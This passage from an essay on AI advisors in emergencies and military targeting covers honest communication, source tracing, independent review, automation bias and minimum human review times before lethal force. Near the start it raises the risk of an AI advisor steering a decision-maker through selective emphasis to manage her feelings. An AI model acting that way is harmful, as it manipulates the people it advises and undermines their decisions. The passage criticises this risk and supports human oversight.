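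His account is a consultant's anecdote, but if the technique works, it should worry us in an AI advisor. Each statement may be true, but the speaker chooses what to emphasize to produce a feeling rather than to inform a decision. OpenAI says its models must not steer users towards an agenda of their own, including through selective emphasis. An AI advisor should describe the worst case when the manager needs to prepare for it, not to manage her mood.

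It can still comfort her. Suppose she asks for the fourth time whether the embankment will hold. The advisor could answer:

> It's still about 30%. Nothing has changed since you last asked. This is a frightening decision to have to make. The next thing that could change the figure is the gauge reading, which should come at 6.50. While you wait, could you ask your deputy to check the list of residents who will need help leaving?

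This reply acknowledges her fear, gives her something useful to do and refers her to a colleague. The CDC advises officials to show their own distress, but that advice doesn't carry over to AI models, because she couldn't check a model's claim to be distressed. OpenAI tells its models not to make confident claims about their own experience.

### Checks inside the organisation

Honest wording can't correct advice based on false information, so organisations need checks that work however the advisor speaks. One such check is source tracing, which links each important statement in a report to its source and marks what an AI model contributed. It would have exposed the weak sourcing behind both the report on the Chinese ship and the claim that Iraq had mobile weapons factories.

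A second reader helps most when that reader has a separate source. Suppose a reader normally misses 20% of false reports. Two independent readers would both miss 4%. But if half of the false reports come from an outdated database that both readers trust, they would both miss 52%, compared with 60% for one reader alone.

The second reader must also be willing to disagree. Chivvis and Kavanagh think an AI advisor could reduce groupthink by suggesting options nobody had considered, or worsen it if people regard the system as all-knowing. One expert at their workshop compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Given the experiments on judging before seeing advice, it would probably help to ask the second reader to write down a view before reading the AI's.

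Kahn and colleagues use case studies of cars, airliners and air defence to recommend training, design and better processes to reduce automation bias. Training that only warns people about machine errors could make them ignore good advice. A better exercise would mix correct and incorrect advice in realistic proportions, and measure how often trainees reject good advice and accept bad advice.

In *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, Mackiewicz (2026) proposes that armed forces require human verification of lethal actions, write reports on where AI choices worked or failed, and set up independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. These are one analyst's proposals, and he reports no trial of them. The reports could be especially valuable because they would include successes, which accident files and boards that investigate only failures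 would miss.

The most specific proposal is a minimum time for human review. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by Jacqueline Viteznik, an analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Commanders could waive the rule when necessary, and it would not cover systems that shoot down incoming rockets, where any delay could be fatal.

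Viteznik bases the five-second figure partly on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. Drivers who had less than about three seconds could not build even a minimal understanding of the situation, and their understanding kept improving until about seven seconds. The upper limit comes from research on combat identification, in which position updates about ten seconds late made identification significantly worse. That finding concerns old information, so it doesn't show how long an officer can safely spend thinking about fresh information. Some evidence supports the proposal, but the choice of five seconds is a judgement.

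Five seconds is enough time to read about 20 words. In Viteznik's opening example, an officer sees a confidence score of 94% and has no time to ask what the other 6% contains. Five seconds wouldn't be enough for that either. The Patriot operator who shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had less than ten seconds, and Viteznik accepts that a five-second minimum would not have solved that problem.

One officer could also approve 720 targets an hour without breaking the rule. A minimum delay would prevent instant approvals, but it wouldn't make anyone check whether a building has become a school. For targets chosen in advance, requiring a recent image of the site would do more to prevent that mistake.
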